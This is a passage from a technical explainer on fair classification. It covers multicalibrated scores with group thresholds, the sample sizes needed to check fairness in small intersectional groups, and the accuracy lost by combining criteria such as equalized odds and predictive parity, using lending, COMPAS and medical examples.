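Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates are not necessarily a sign of discrimination. They imagine forecasts for ten winter days that give an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second, so the forecasts were accurate. But on the dry days, the first city had been given a much higher chance of rain. Tay-Sachs disease is a more serious example. It is more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so lowering their predicted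 risk to equalise error rates would give them worse medical information.

The argument for making scores accurate in every subgroup is strongest when people want to know their own risk, as in a genetic test. Lenders, however, use scores to decide who gets a loan, and a group may repay less often because past discrimination lowered its members' wages. An accurate score carries that disadvantage into the lender's decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest applying a further correction, such as the one by Hardt and colleagues, to a multicalibrated score.

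### Adding a fairness requirement afterwards

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, worked out such a combination for overlapping groups. Their main example limits differences in the FPR. The lender sets one number, $\lambda_g$, for each group g and approves an applicant whose score exceeds

$$\frac{1+\Lambda(x)}{2+\Lambda(x)},\qquad \Lambda(x)=\sum_g\lambda_g\,(g(x)-\beta_g)$$

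where g(x) is 1 if the applicant belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of all defaulters. (The inequality reverses if the denominator is negative.) With every $\lambda_g$ at zero, the threshold is 0.5. Suppose men and the majority each account for half of all defaulters, and the lender sets $\lambda$ to 0.4 for men and 0.6 for the majority. The thresholds are then 0.60 for majority men, 0.52 for majority women, 0.47 for minority men and 0.33 for minority women.

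The lender finds these numbers by repeatedly raising $\lambda_g$ for groups whose estimated FPR is too high and lowering it for groups whose estimated FPR is too low. This requires people's scores and groups but no record of who repaid, because the lender uses the scores in place of the outcomes. The final rule picks at random among the rules from all the rounds of adjustment.

Yang and colleagues derived similar thresholds for a lender that knows the true probabilities. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated score can take their place. The resulting rule is then nearly as accurate as the best fair model in a chosen class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. For this, the score must be multicalibrated for all of the following:

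- each group in the fairness requirement
- the people whom each model in the class would approve
- the overlap between each such set of people and each group
- the people whom the threshold rule itself would approve, for any values of $\lambda$ up to a set limit

If the groups don't overlap, the first condition implies the last. When groups overlap, the last condition is an additional requirement, and a score that is accurate for each sex and each ethnic group may not satisfy it.

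The scores must also be extremely precise. If α is the multicalibration error, the theorem allows the rule's error rate to exceed that of the best fair model by up to 5α + 4√α. With α at 0.01, this is 45 percentage points, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering the bound to 4 points requires an α of 0.0001. The bound is for the worst case, and real scores may do much better. The rule also uses each applicant's group memberships and, like the requirement of Kearns and colleagues, weights each gap by the group's size.

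This approach lets the lender change the fairness requirement later without retraining the score. Equalised scores lack the information needed to undo or replace the adjustment.

In an experiment on census data from Pennsylvania, with sex and race as overlapping groups, the method kept the largest difference in false positive rate, weighted by group size, to 0.0098, within the limit of 0.01. The scores came from standard boosted decision trees without multicalibration. The experiment shows that the threshold rule can work with such scores, but it did not test whether multicalibrating them first would make the results fairer or more accurate.

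## Checking the result when some groups are small

A lender can adjust its thresholds until every group has the same true positive rate (TPR) in its records, but the groups' rates may still differ widely among future applicants. Suppose the records include only 25 minority women who repaid, and the lender sets their threshold just low enough to approve 15 of them, a TPR of 60%. Because a different 25 women would have had different scores, the lender could plausibly approve anywhere from 39% to 76% of all minority women who would repay at that threshold.

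If the lender sets every group's threshold this way, the measured gap on these records is zero, whatever the true gaps are. Putzel and Lee's linear program had this problem, and it often increased the disparity on held-out data.

### How many records a group needs

To estimate a rate near p to within a margin m at 95% confidence, the lender needs about

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

people. For a TPR near 60% and a margin of 5 points, this is 369 people who repaid. If half of all applicants repay and the group makes up 10% of them, only one record in 20 counts, so the lender needs about 7,400 records. A group that makes up 1% needs about 74,000.

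| Margin | Repayers needed in the group | Records, 10% group | Records, 1% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 93 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| ±5 points | 369 | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| ±2.5 points | 1,476 | 30,000 | 295,000 |

These figures are for one group's rate. The estimated gap between two groups includes the errors in both rates, so with 369 repayers in each group, the lender knows the gap only to within 7 points. Checking equalized odds also requires enough defaulters in each group. Checking demographic parity requires the least data because it uses every applicant, whether or not they repaid.

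### Why the largest gap comes out too large

A fairness report often gives the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups. With many groups, some will have unusually high or low measured rates by chance, and the gap is calculated from those groups. The table shows the average largest gap when every group's true TPR is 60%, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Number of groups | 100 repayers in each | 369 repayers in each |
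|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 4 | 10 points | 5.3 points |
| 16 | 17 points | 9.0 points |
| 40 | 21 points | 11 points |

Even with 369 repayers in each of 40 groups, a lender that treats every group equally would usually fail a 10-point tolerance by chance. With 16 groups of 100 repayers each, the gap between the highest and lowest groups would have to exceed about 24 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

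Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same upward bias in every summary of group differences they examined, including ratios and average deviations. When they simulated 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

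Their remedy is to measure the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias has a simple form:

$$E[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\text{average sampling variance}$$

The lender can estimate the last term and subtract it. For example, with 100 groups of 50 people and a true accuracy of 80% in each, the sampling variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. Without the correction, accuracy would seem to vary across groups with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, when the true standard deviation is zero.

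Bootstrapping, the usual way to put an interval around such a figure, makes the problem worse. It draws many new samples from the data and recalculates the result for each, which adds a second layer of noise to the chance differences already in the observed rates. In simulations of groups with equal true rates, 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even after Lum and colleagues subtracted the sampling variance once. After they subtracted both layers of noise, more than 99% of the intervals contained zero. When the groups really differed, 93% to 95% of the intervals corrected this way contained the true variance.

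On the Adult census data, the uncorrected intervals showed significant differences in TPR between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals were compatible with no difference.

A corrected variance is useful for comparing models, but it can hide one badly treated group. If 39 groups have the same TPR and the fortieth is 30 points lower, the standard deviation across the groups is less than 5 points. The lender therefore still has to look at each group.

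### Guarantees that depend on the smallest group

In their work on overlapping groups, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved limits on how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best fair one. Ignoring logarithms, the sampling error in their accuracy bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of records. The sampling error in their unfairness bound depends in the same way on the number of people in the smallest listed group. With 100,000 records and a smallest group of 100, the second error is about 32 times the first, and adding another 100,000 majority men would not reduce it.

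They think this dependence seems unavoidable, since nobody can control a group's disparity without estimating it. The choice of groups therefore matters. If the lender requires fairness for each attribute separately, the smallest group might be the smallest ethnic group, which is much larger than the smallest intersection of groups. Weighting disparities by group size also weakens the dependence, but protects small groups less.

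The plug-in method inserts estimated probabilities into the formula for the best rule, so its guarantee also depends on how accurate those estimates are. In the reported experiments, it seemed to violate the fairness requirement on new data more often than the alternative, which retrains a classifier at each step.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) builds a safety margin into the adjustment. To keep the true gap at or below α, the method fits the thresholds so that the gap in the data is at most α − ε, where ε grows as the groups shrink. The true gap then stays within α with a chosen probability, such as 95%, whatever the distribution of the data. The guarantee requires fitting the adjustment on records that were not used to train the base classifier.

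The published formula for ε is far too cautious to use directly. For equal opportunity between two groups, a margin of 5 points would require about 57 million repayers in each group. Hou and Zhang did not try to find the smallest possible margin, and a lender could use an ordinary 95% margin of error as a rough substitute. With 369 repayers in each group, this margin is 7 points, so a lender that wants a true gap below 10 points would choose thresholds that keep the measured gap within 3 points. With 100 repayers in each group, the margin is nearly 14 points, and no choice of thresholds could give reasonable assurance that the true gap is below 10.

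A better algorithm wouldn't remove this limit. Hou and Zhang prove that if the tolerance is small compared with the sampling error, any method guaranteed to meet that tolerance must, for some populations, lose an amount of accuracy that does not shrink towards zero.

### Estimating rates in sparse groups

Morina and colleagues compared three ways to estimate ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between two groups' rates. (This is the ε of differential fairness, not a safety margin.) The smoothed estimate adds small constants to the counts:

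$$\hat p=\frac{\text{positives}+a}{\text{people}+a+b}$$

The bootstrap estimate repeats this calculation on 1,000 resampled datasets and averages the results. The Bayesian estimate starts from a prior distribution for each group's rate, updates it with the group's data, and averages ε over 1,000 draws from the updated distributions.

They tested these on synthetic data with six groups. The sparse group made up 5% of the population and had a positive rate of 5%, while the largest made up 55% and had a positive rate of 95%. The ratio of these two rates is 19, so the true ε was ln(19) = 2.94.

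In a dataset of 100 people, the sparse group would have about five members, and there is a 77% chance that none is positive. If none is, the smoothed estimate of ε would be about 6.2 with a and b at 0.01, as in the experiment, which is a ratio of more than 450. With a and b at 1, it would be about 1.9, a ratio of less than 7. The smoothed estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the arbitrary choice of a and b. The Bayesian estimate, with the experiment's prior, would be about 4.7, which is still too high but closer than 6.2.

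All three estimates approached the true value as the dataset grew towards 2,500 people. The Bayesian estimate had the smallest mean squared error at every size. The bootstrap did slightly worse than simple smoothing on small datasets, because a resample can leave out the few informative cases. If a group has a single positive member, about 37% of resamples omit that person. The Bayesian method's advantage was shown in only one invented population, and a prior that works well for a 5% rate may work less well for other rates.

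### A test that adapts to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's approval rate differs from everyone else's by more than chance would explain. The procedure counts the approved and refused people inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which relies on the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation with a prior that treats all possible rates as equally plausible. The procedure reports a violation if the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

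One group in the Adult data, girls under 18 in the race category "Other", has only two members and illustrates the reason for switching. The Wald interval for their gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for two people. When a model gives everyone in a group the same prediction, the estimated variance within that group is zero, so the formula includes no uncertainty about that group's rate. The bootstrap gave the same interval because every resample of the group is identical. The Bayesian interval ran from −19 to +49 points. For a group of 210, the methods gave nearly the same interval.

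Ferrara and colleagues also calculated when a group is too small for any disparity to count as evidence. If the model refuses half of all applicants, the test finds a disadvantage in a group of 10 only when at least nine are refused. If the model refuses 90%, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group smaller than 35, even when everyone in it is refused.

On the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged one small group in about half of 20 random splits, while the new test gave the same result each time. This consistency is weak evidence for the new test, because it rarely detects anything in small groups. In large groups, it can flag trivial gaps because they are statistically significant.

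The deeper problem is that a developer passes the test unless the data show unequal treatment, so one with little data about minority women will usually pass. In a study of hospital data, *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) found no detectable variation between groups in the share of high-risk patients whom a model missed. They attributed this to small samples rather than equal treatment.

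### A checking procedure

A lender can reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that each gap is within the tolerance. This leads to the following procedure:

1. Divide the records into three parts, for training the base classifier, fitting the adjustment and testing the result. Divide each intersection separately so that all parts include it.
2. Fit the adjustment to a stricter tolerance than the one it must meet.
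3. On the test data, calculate an interval for the difference between each group's rate and everyone else's, using a Bayesian method where counts are small.
4. Pass the group if the whole interval lies within the tolerance, and fail it if the whole interval lies outside.
5. Mark every other group as undecided, and publish its size and interval along with the rest.

With a 10-point tolerance, a group with an interval of −4 to +6 passes, one with −25 to −12 fails, and one with −22 to +8 is undecided. If the TPR is near 60%, a group with fewer than about 93 repayers in the test data can't pass even if its measured gap is zero. The lender can work this out before collecting any results, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient group later.

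Splitting the data leaves few records from small groups for each step. If 1% of a lender's 100,000 applicants belong to a group and half of that group repays, a 60/20/20 split leaves 100 of the group's repayers for fitting the threshold and 100 for testing it. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the records. The lender divides them into, say, five parts, runs the whole process five times with a different part held out each time, and combines the held-out results. Each record is used once for testing, but the combined result evaluates the procedure rather than the final thresholds. With either method, a lender that keeps revising the adjustment until it passes is using its test data for fitting.

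Checking many groups also produces false alarms. With 40 groups and 95% intervals, about two intervals will exclude their true value by chance. Himmelreich and colleagues note that tests must account for multiple comparisons when people belong to several groups. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 40, which makes each interval about 65% wider. The lender needs this correction before concluding that a particular group's thresholds fail. Certifying that all groups pass doesn't require it, because a group with an excessive gap blocks certification unless that group passes by chance.

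### After deployment

A model that passes a fairness check can become unfair as the population changes. *Fairness drift* means that a model's performance changes differently for different groups. *Emerging algorithmic bias* tracked models that predicted death, pneumonia and readmission within 30 days of surgery, using 1,739,666 cases from US veterans' hospitals. Researchers trained the models on data from 2013 and checked them by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups shifted over time, both in the original models and in versions updated to maintain overall performance. Some updates restored fairness, but others widened the gaps.

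A lender should therefore refit and retest its adjustment whenever it updates the base classifier. Between updates, it can monitor approval rates and the mix of applicants immediately, but it can't measure error rates until loans are repaid. Checking 40 groups every quarter for five years takes 800 comparisons, about 40 of which would raise a false alarm at the 5% level. It makes sense to pool several quarters for small groups and to decide in advance what size of gap triggers action. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists when to pause a clinical tool as an unsettled question. A hospital can't simply switch off a tool if the alternative might treat patients less equally.

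Errors in the attribute records can hide a disparity even in a large sample, because a small error rate in a large group can add many wrong members to a small one. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 repayers belong to the majority and have a TPR of 80%, while the other 50 belong to the minority and have a TPR of 60%. If the lender mistakenly records 2% of the majority repayers as minority, the recorded minority grows to 69 people, 19 of whom actually belong to the majority. Its measured TPR rises to about 66%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 14.

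In this example the mistakes are unrelated to the lender's decisions. If they are related, the measured gap can be too large or too small, as it can when a lender estimates ethnicity from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) derives the resulting error for approval rates and for true and false positive rates. It also uses two sensitivity parameters to turn assumptions about the estimates into a plausible range for the disparity. Collecting the true attributes of even a small random sample would help a lender choose those assumptions.

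Records with missing protected attributes need a separate check. A lender that drops everyone who didn't state their ethnicity assumes they resemble the people who did. It can at least compare the two sets of applicants and report the unstated group's approval and error rates. An attribute-aware rule also needs an explicit threshold for these applicants, or the software may handle them in a way nobody chose.

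### Who pays for a small sample

Merging small groups is the easiest remedy, but it disadvantages whoever is worst off within the merged group. If 30 repayers with a TPR of 40% join 70 with a TPR of 70%, the combined rate is 61%, which looks acceptable, but a shared threshold leaves the 30 people as far behind as before. In the hospital data of Herlihy and colleagues, a sample of 5,000 patients included only six Hispanic women over 80, and nearly half of the 32 intersections had fewer than 25 patients. They warn that evaluators often leave such groups out or combine them into a category such as "other". Combining the age bands of Hispanic women would be easier to defend than combining unrelated minorities, if age has little effect on the results.

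Morina and colleagues suggest reducing overfitting by making some intersections share a threshold. The lender can still report results for each of those groups separately.

Borrowing strength keeps the groups separate but uses information from the others. An empirical Bayes estimate, for example, moves each group's observed rate towards the average, and moves it further when the group is small:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{average}+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}\,(\text{observed rate}-\text{average})$$

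Here τ² is the variance of the true rates between groups and $\sigma_g^2$ is the sampling variance for group g. Herlihy and colleagues use a regression that also includes shared attributes and medical history, so an estimate for Hispanic women over 80 uses data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other patients over 80. Both approaches gave much more accurate estimates than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of up to 25. However, the regression's intervals were at most about 20% narrower, the same reduction that 56% more data would give. Using data from other groups therefore improves the estimate of a group's rate more than it helps determine whether the group passes.

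Shrinking each group's estimated TPR toward the average works least well for a small group that really is different. Suppose the average TPR is 60%, the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a group of 10 repayers has an observed TPR of 30%. The formula gives an estimate of 57%. This is a sensible correction if the low observed rate is due to chance, but if it reflects discrimination specific to that intersection, the correction hides it. The problem disappears only when the lender has enough data not to need the method. With 400 repayers, for example, the estimate would be 36%.

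A looser tolerance for small groups has a more obvious drawback, because it could leave their members at a larger disadvantage. But a tight tolerance doesn't necessarily protect them. The lender would be fitting the small groups' thresholds to noise, which could leave their members worse off than before, and it might reduce accuracy for other groups to match a rate that only reflects noise. Using the looser tolerance is more honest if the lender publishes it and tightens it as records accumulate.

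Collecting more data is the only way to reduce the uncertainty without assuming that groups are alike. If a group makes up 1% of the population, finding 369 repayers takes about 740 people when sampling the group directly, compared with 74,000 when sampling the general population. The lender pays for the direct sampling, and members of the group give up more privacy than other people do. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To measure the TPR properly, it would have to approve a random sample of those applicants, some of whom would default.

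## How much accuracy is lost, and who loses it

A lender that has measured the gap between its groups on held-out data also needs to know how much accuracy it would lose by closing that gap. The loss depends on the scores, the tolerance and the number of groups, but most of all on which fairness criteria the lender combines. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) measured the loss for up to four criteria at once in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*.

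### One point for each group

Any rule gives a group a TPR and an FPR, which together are a point on the ROC plot. With thresholds and coin tosses, the lender can reach every point between the group's ROC curve and the diagonal. Where the curve dips inward, choosing at random between two thresholds also lets the lender reach points up to the straight line across the dip. Any higher point requires a better score.

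Jiang and Dobriban's method picks one attainable point for each group, choosing the most accurate combination that meets every tolerance. Predictive parity becomes linear only when the share of approved applicants who repay is fixed, so the method solves a linear program for each of 1,000 possible values of that share.

By Chouldechova's formula, fixing the positive predictive value restricts a group to a straight line from the bottom left corner of the plot. Allowing a tolerance widens the line into a wedge. With a value of 80%, the line has a slope of 4 for a group in which half repay. For a group in which 80% repay, the slope is 1, so the line is the diagonal and coin tosses would satisfy the requirement.

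An invented example shows how each criterion narrows the choice. A lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. In one group 80% repay, and in the other 50% do. The lender's yes-or-no predictions have a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, so accuracy is 80%. Without scores, the attainable points on a plot of TPR against FPR form a triangle. Its corners are the lender's current predictions, approving nobody and approving everybody. The table gives the highest possible accuracy under each criterion.

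| Requirement | Exact equality | Tolerance of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 80% | 80% |
| Equalized odds and demographic parity | 65% | 77% |
| Both of these and predictive parity | 35% | 70% |

Equalized odds does not reduce accuracy because the groups already have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Adding exact demographic parity forces the TPR to equal the FPR, and the best rule that meets this condition approves everyone. If exact predictive parity is also required, the only rule left refuses everyone, so there are no approved applicants to compare. A tolerance of 10 points makes useful rules possible again, but the three criteria together still reduce accuracy by 10 points.

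Adding groups also narrows the choice of rules. With 40 groups, all 40 approval rates must fit into one band no wider than the tolerance, and one group with a low ROC curve can limit the rest, as minority women did in the earlier four-group example. Splitting a group has one compensating advantage, because the rule can then use a different threshold for each part.

After choosing the points, the method builds a decision rule that achieves them. A point on the edge of the attainable region needs only one threshold, or a random choice between two neighbouring ones. A point inside the region needs extra randomness. One version of the method replaces the decisions of a random share of the group with a biased coin toss, much as Fairlearn does, and the other reverses approvals and refusals with set probabilities. Both search for the thresholds that require the fewest random changes. These changes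 can affect anyone in the group, and Jiang and Dobriban leave the problem of confining them to part of the group for future work.

### What four criteria cost

Jiang and Dobriban tested the method on COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a dataset of 1,664,500 people from a 2018 American census survey. The ACSIncome task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network on 30% of the data, fitted the adjustment on another 35% and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over 50 random splits. The adjustment had to satisfy demographic parity, equal TPRs, equal FPRs and predictive parity, each with a tolerance of 5 points. They compared it with Xian and Zhao's LinearPost, which they required to satisfy only demographic parity.

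| | COMPAS, two races | ACSIncome, two sexes | ACSIncome, five races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no adjustment | 68% | 79% | 79% |
| Accuracy, demographic parity only | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy, all four criteria | 61% | 75% | 69% |
| Predictive parity gap, demographic parity only | 15 points | 14 points | 35 points |
| Predictive parity gap, all four criteria | 7 points | 5 points | 7 points |

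Most of the accuracy loss seems to come from enforcing predictive parity. On COMPAS, the rule fitted only for demographic parity lost one point of accuracy and also reduced the TPR gap to 4 points and the FPR gap to 3. The other six points were lost mainly to predictive parity. The results for the two sexes in ACSIncome follow the same pattern. Among the five races, demographic parity alone left TPR and FPR gaps of 7 and 9 points, so not all of the additional loss there comes from predictive parity.

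A better post-processing method would hardly have improved accuracy. Jiang and Dobriban also fitted the adjustment to the test data itself to find the highest accuracy possible with these scores. It was 62% on COMPAS, 75% for the two sexes and 69% for the five races. A lender that finds such losses unacceptable therefore needs a better model or fewer criteria.

Accuracy fell more with five races than with two sexes, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more groups, because the initial gap in the rate of positive predictions was also larger for race, at 25 points compared with 17 for sex.

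Some of the reported successes depend on a lenient test. Jiang and Dobriban count a criterion as satisfied if the result is within two standard deviations of the tolerance, so methods with more variable results pass more easily. The predictive parity gap among races counted as a success although it averaged 7 points on the test data, above the tolerance of 5. An older method called META also satisfied all four criteria on COMPAS by this standard, with an accuracy of 50% and a standard deviation of 17 points in its demographic parity gap.

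The paper also describes the changes to the original classifier's predictions as few, about 6% on COMPAS and 3% on ACSIncome. These percentages count only the random changes, not the decisions that changed because a threshold moved. Accuracy fell by 10 points among the five races, so at least 10% of decisions must have changed. Random changes to 3% of decisions can explain at most 3 of those points, and the moved thresholds must account for the rest.

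### When the adjusted model is worse than no model

In a second experiment, Jiang and Dobriban required equal opportunity, predictive parity and equal false omission rates (the share of negative predictions that are wrong). They doubled the tolerance to 10 points because a tolerance of 5 often left no solution. The table compares both experiments for the five races, with gaps in percentage points.

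| | No adjustment | Four criteria, tolerance 5 | Three criteria, tolerance 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% | 57% |
| Gap in rate of positive predictions | 25 | 5 | 48 |
| Gap in TPR | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| Gap in FPR | 9 | 3 | 57 |
| Gap in share of positive predictions that are correct | 23 | 7 | 11 |
| Gap in false omission rate | 8 | 23 | 11 |

The adjusted model's accuracy of 57% is lower than that of predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. That prediction would be right more than 60% of the time in ACSIncome, where fewer than four in ten people earn more than that amount. Measured against the same baseline, enforcing the four criteria in the first experiment removed more than half of the accuracy the model had added.

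Predicting "no" for everyone doesn't work here, because each race's false omission rate would then equal its share of high earners, and these shares differ by more than the tolerance. Even with 10 points allowed, the method found no solution in 66% of the runs. When this happens, it automatically multiplies all three tolerances by the smallest common factor that makes a solution possible, which loosened them by about 4% on average. A developer should check whether the tolerances were loosened before reporting that a model met its target.

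Gaps widened on the criteria left out of each experiment. Under the three criteria, the gap in positive predictions almost doubled and the FPR gap rose from 9 to 57 points. Under the four criteria, the gap in false omission rate nearly tripled. Applying the same three criteria between the sexes, however, barely reduced accuracy, because the sexes already differed little in predictive parity or false omission rate. A lender that measured these gaps first would have a good idea of which combinations it could apply without losing much accuracy.

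Jiang and Dobriban's five-race test involves one protected attribute with five values, although they describe it as having multiple protected attributes. They never cross race with sex, but their program would accept the ten combinations as ten groups. There is much less evidence on how much accuracy this would lose. Yang and colleagues lost about one point of accuracy on Adult when they equalised false positive rates among four combinations of sex and race. Morina and colleagues lost even less with 16 intersections, but under a very loose fairness limit. Neither result covers predictive parity combined with other criteria, which is where Jiang and Dobriban found the large losses.

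### Why an earlier study found almost no loss

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, were more optimistic, concluding that trade-offs between definitions of fairness can be negligible. They divided scores into bins and moved people between bins with probabilities that depended on their group, to reduce violations of demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. In two comparisons on test data, the AUC fell only from 0.7471 to 0.7470 and from 0.8319 to 0.8310.

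Several differences explain the contrast. Hsu and colleagues aimed to halve gaps that were already small, while Jiang and Dobriban had to reduce gaps of up to 28 points to 5. Hsu and colleagues also measured the gap separately in each bin, which produces small numbers. With ten bins, a gap of 2 points in each of the top five could add up to 10 points in the approval rate. The gap in predictive parity, the criterion that reduces accuracy most, fell only from 0.109 to 0.099 in one comparison and rose from 0.147 to 0.155 in the other.

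When Jiang and Dobriban ran this method on COMPAS, accuracy fell from 68% to 63%, while the demographic parity gap only narrowed from 28 points to 26. The test was slightly unfair, because the method fixes each group's threshold at its median score when decisions are yes-or-no. The small losses that Hsu and colleagues found are credible for modest improvements in fairness, but they don't show that a lender can bring large gaps within a tight tolerance on all three criteria without losing much accuracy.

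### Levelling down

Overall accuracy doesn't show whose decisions got worse. Moving a group's threshold keeps the group on its ROC curve, but changing its predictions at random moves it inside the curve, where another rule would give it both a higher TPR and a lower FPR. If the lender reaches equality through such random changes and nobody else gains, it has levelled down, as in the four-group example.

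Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness methods equalise groups by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. One of their examples is cancer screening. Suppose, with invented figures, that two groups each contain 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, and that a model finds 90 of the cancers in the first group and 70 in the second. A hospital could equalise the true positive rates by missing 20 more cancers in the first group, which would help nobody in the second. Or it could lower the threshold for the second group, which would find 20 more cancers there but cause perhaps 500 more false alarms.

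Equal opportunity treats these solutions as equally fair, but maximising accuracy would select the first because it adds fewer errors. Missing 20 more cancers adds 20 errors, while finding 20 more adds 500 false alarms, a net increase of 480 errors. The harm comes partly from the objective, which gives a missed cancer the same weight as an unnecessary follow-up test. If a missed cancer counted more than 25 times as much as a false alarm, finding the extra cancers would be worthwhile even without a fairness requirement.

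Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, such as a minimum TPR. These constraints are easy to add to a linear program, and the idea resembles the sufficiency that Himmelreich and colleagues later defended. In the four-group lending example, requiring a TPR of at least 75% for every group would leave majority men at 80% and give an overall accuracy of 75.7%, compared with 74.9% when every group must have exactly 75%.

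One reply is that group criteria are meant to test whether shortfalls fall unfairly on one group, not to describe the ideal outcome. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue this in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, pointing out that no real system gives everyone what they should get. They imagine a class in which everyone deserves a B, but the teacher gives a C to each member of one small group. Comparing group averages exposes the bias, even though marks vary little across the class and everyone gets at least a C.

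This reply is a better argument for using equality to test for bias than for making it a target. If the teacher responded by giving everyone a C, the averages would match, but the students marked unfairly would be no better off. Hertweck and colleagues accept that equality criteria can cause levelling down. They regard minimum levels as a legitimate alternative for anyone who thinks, say, that it is enough for at least 90% of every group to get what they need, even if one group reaches 100%. They think people can reasonably disagree about whether the remaining gap is unjust.

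They also warn against applying a minimum to a group's average benefit. If 5% of a group are far above the level they need and 95% are just below it, the average can meet the minimum even though almost everyone falls short. Counting the share of people who reach the level avoids this problem.

Hardt and colleagues gave a more practical defence of equalized odds. They argued that it shifts the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can respond by improving the model. This is a reasonable argument for a lender, which loses profit until its score works better for minority applicants. It is much weaker for cancer screening, where giving the hospital this incentive would mean missed diagnoses for patients. Even in lending, part of the burden falls on creditworthy applicants while the lender looks for better data.

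The levelling-down objection is also weaker when the benefit is scarce. If a lender can make only 500 loans, it can't approve more minority applicants without approving fewer others. Because some people gain when others lose, the dispute is about how to distribute the loans.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) offers a compromise that combines equality with a minimum baseline for each group. A lender could use each group's rates before the adjustment as the baseline, so that no group's TPR may fall and no group's FPR may rise. This prevents levelling down, but it may also make equality impossible. If one group's ROC curve lies below another group's starting point, no adjustment can satisfy both the baselines and exact equalized odds until the lender improves the score. Until then, the lender would have to accept a tolerance and publish the remaining gap.

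### When the recorded labels are biased

All these losses are measured against recorded labels. If the labels are biased, predictions can become more accurate even as their measured accuracy falls. Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss a well-known American case in which software selected patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Costs were a poor proxy for illness because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

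Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 300 who need extra care. The records correctly identify all 300 in the majority but only 200 in the minority, and the model reproduces the records perfectly. Its measured accuracy is 100%, but its true accuracy is 95%, because it misses 100 of the 2,000 patients. The hospital then requires demographic parity, so the model must select 100 more minority patients.

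| | Accuracy against the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 100% | 95% |
| The 100 extra patients are those the records missed | 95% | 100% |
| The 100 extra patients are a random choice | 95% | 91% |

The measured loss is 5 points in both cases, although one adjustment corrects every mistake and the other makes the selection worse. Biased labels alone therefore do not justify an adjustment. It also matters whether the score can identify the people the records overlooked, and a score trained on those records may rank them low.

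Biased labels distort the fairness measurements too. Before the adjustment, the model's TPR on the recorded labels is 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity appears to hold, but the minority's actual TPR is 67%. Equalized odds and predictive parity also depend on the recorded labels. Because demographic parity doesn't depend on them, there is an argument for at least reporting it when there is reason to distrust the labels.

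COMPAS has a related problem, because its data record new arrests rather than new offences. If the police are more likely to arrest black people who offend than other people who offend, the labels exaggerate the difference in reoffending. Some of the accuracy that appears to be lost under a fairness requirement would then be accuracy at predicting arrests rather than reoffending, but the data can't show how much.

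The best remedy is a better label, which the hospital could get by having doctors assess a random sample from each group. It could then use those assessments to check both accuracy and fairness. If it can only guess at the size of the bias, it can recalculate the results for several plausible values and see whether its choice of adjustment changes.

### Choosing a tolerance

To choose a tolerance, a lender can refit its adjustment at several values and compare accuracy with disparity. Refitting is usually quick, although Jiang and Dobriban's slowest run, on the full ACSIncome data, took about an hour.

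The next table does this for the earlier example, in which the lender shifted its thresholds by sex and by ethnicity for four groups of 250 applicants. The tolerance applies separately to the gap in approval rates between the sexes and to the gap between the ethnic groups. The last four columns give the share of creditworthy applicants the lender refuses.

| Tolerance | Accuracy | Majority men | Majority women | Minority men | Minority women |
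|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 65.25% | 14% | 21% | 38% | 69% |
| 20 points | 64.75% | 22% | 30% | 28% | 55% |
| 10 points | 64.00% | 31% | 30% | 28% | 43% |
| 5 points | 63.44% | 35% | 30% | 28% | 37% |
| 0 points | 62.75% | 40% | 30% | 28% | 32% |

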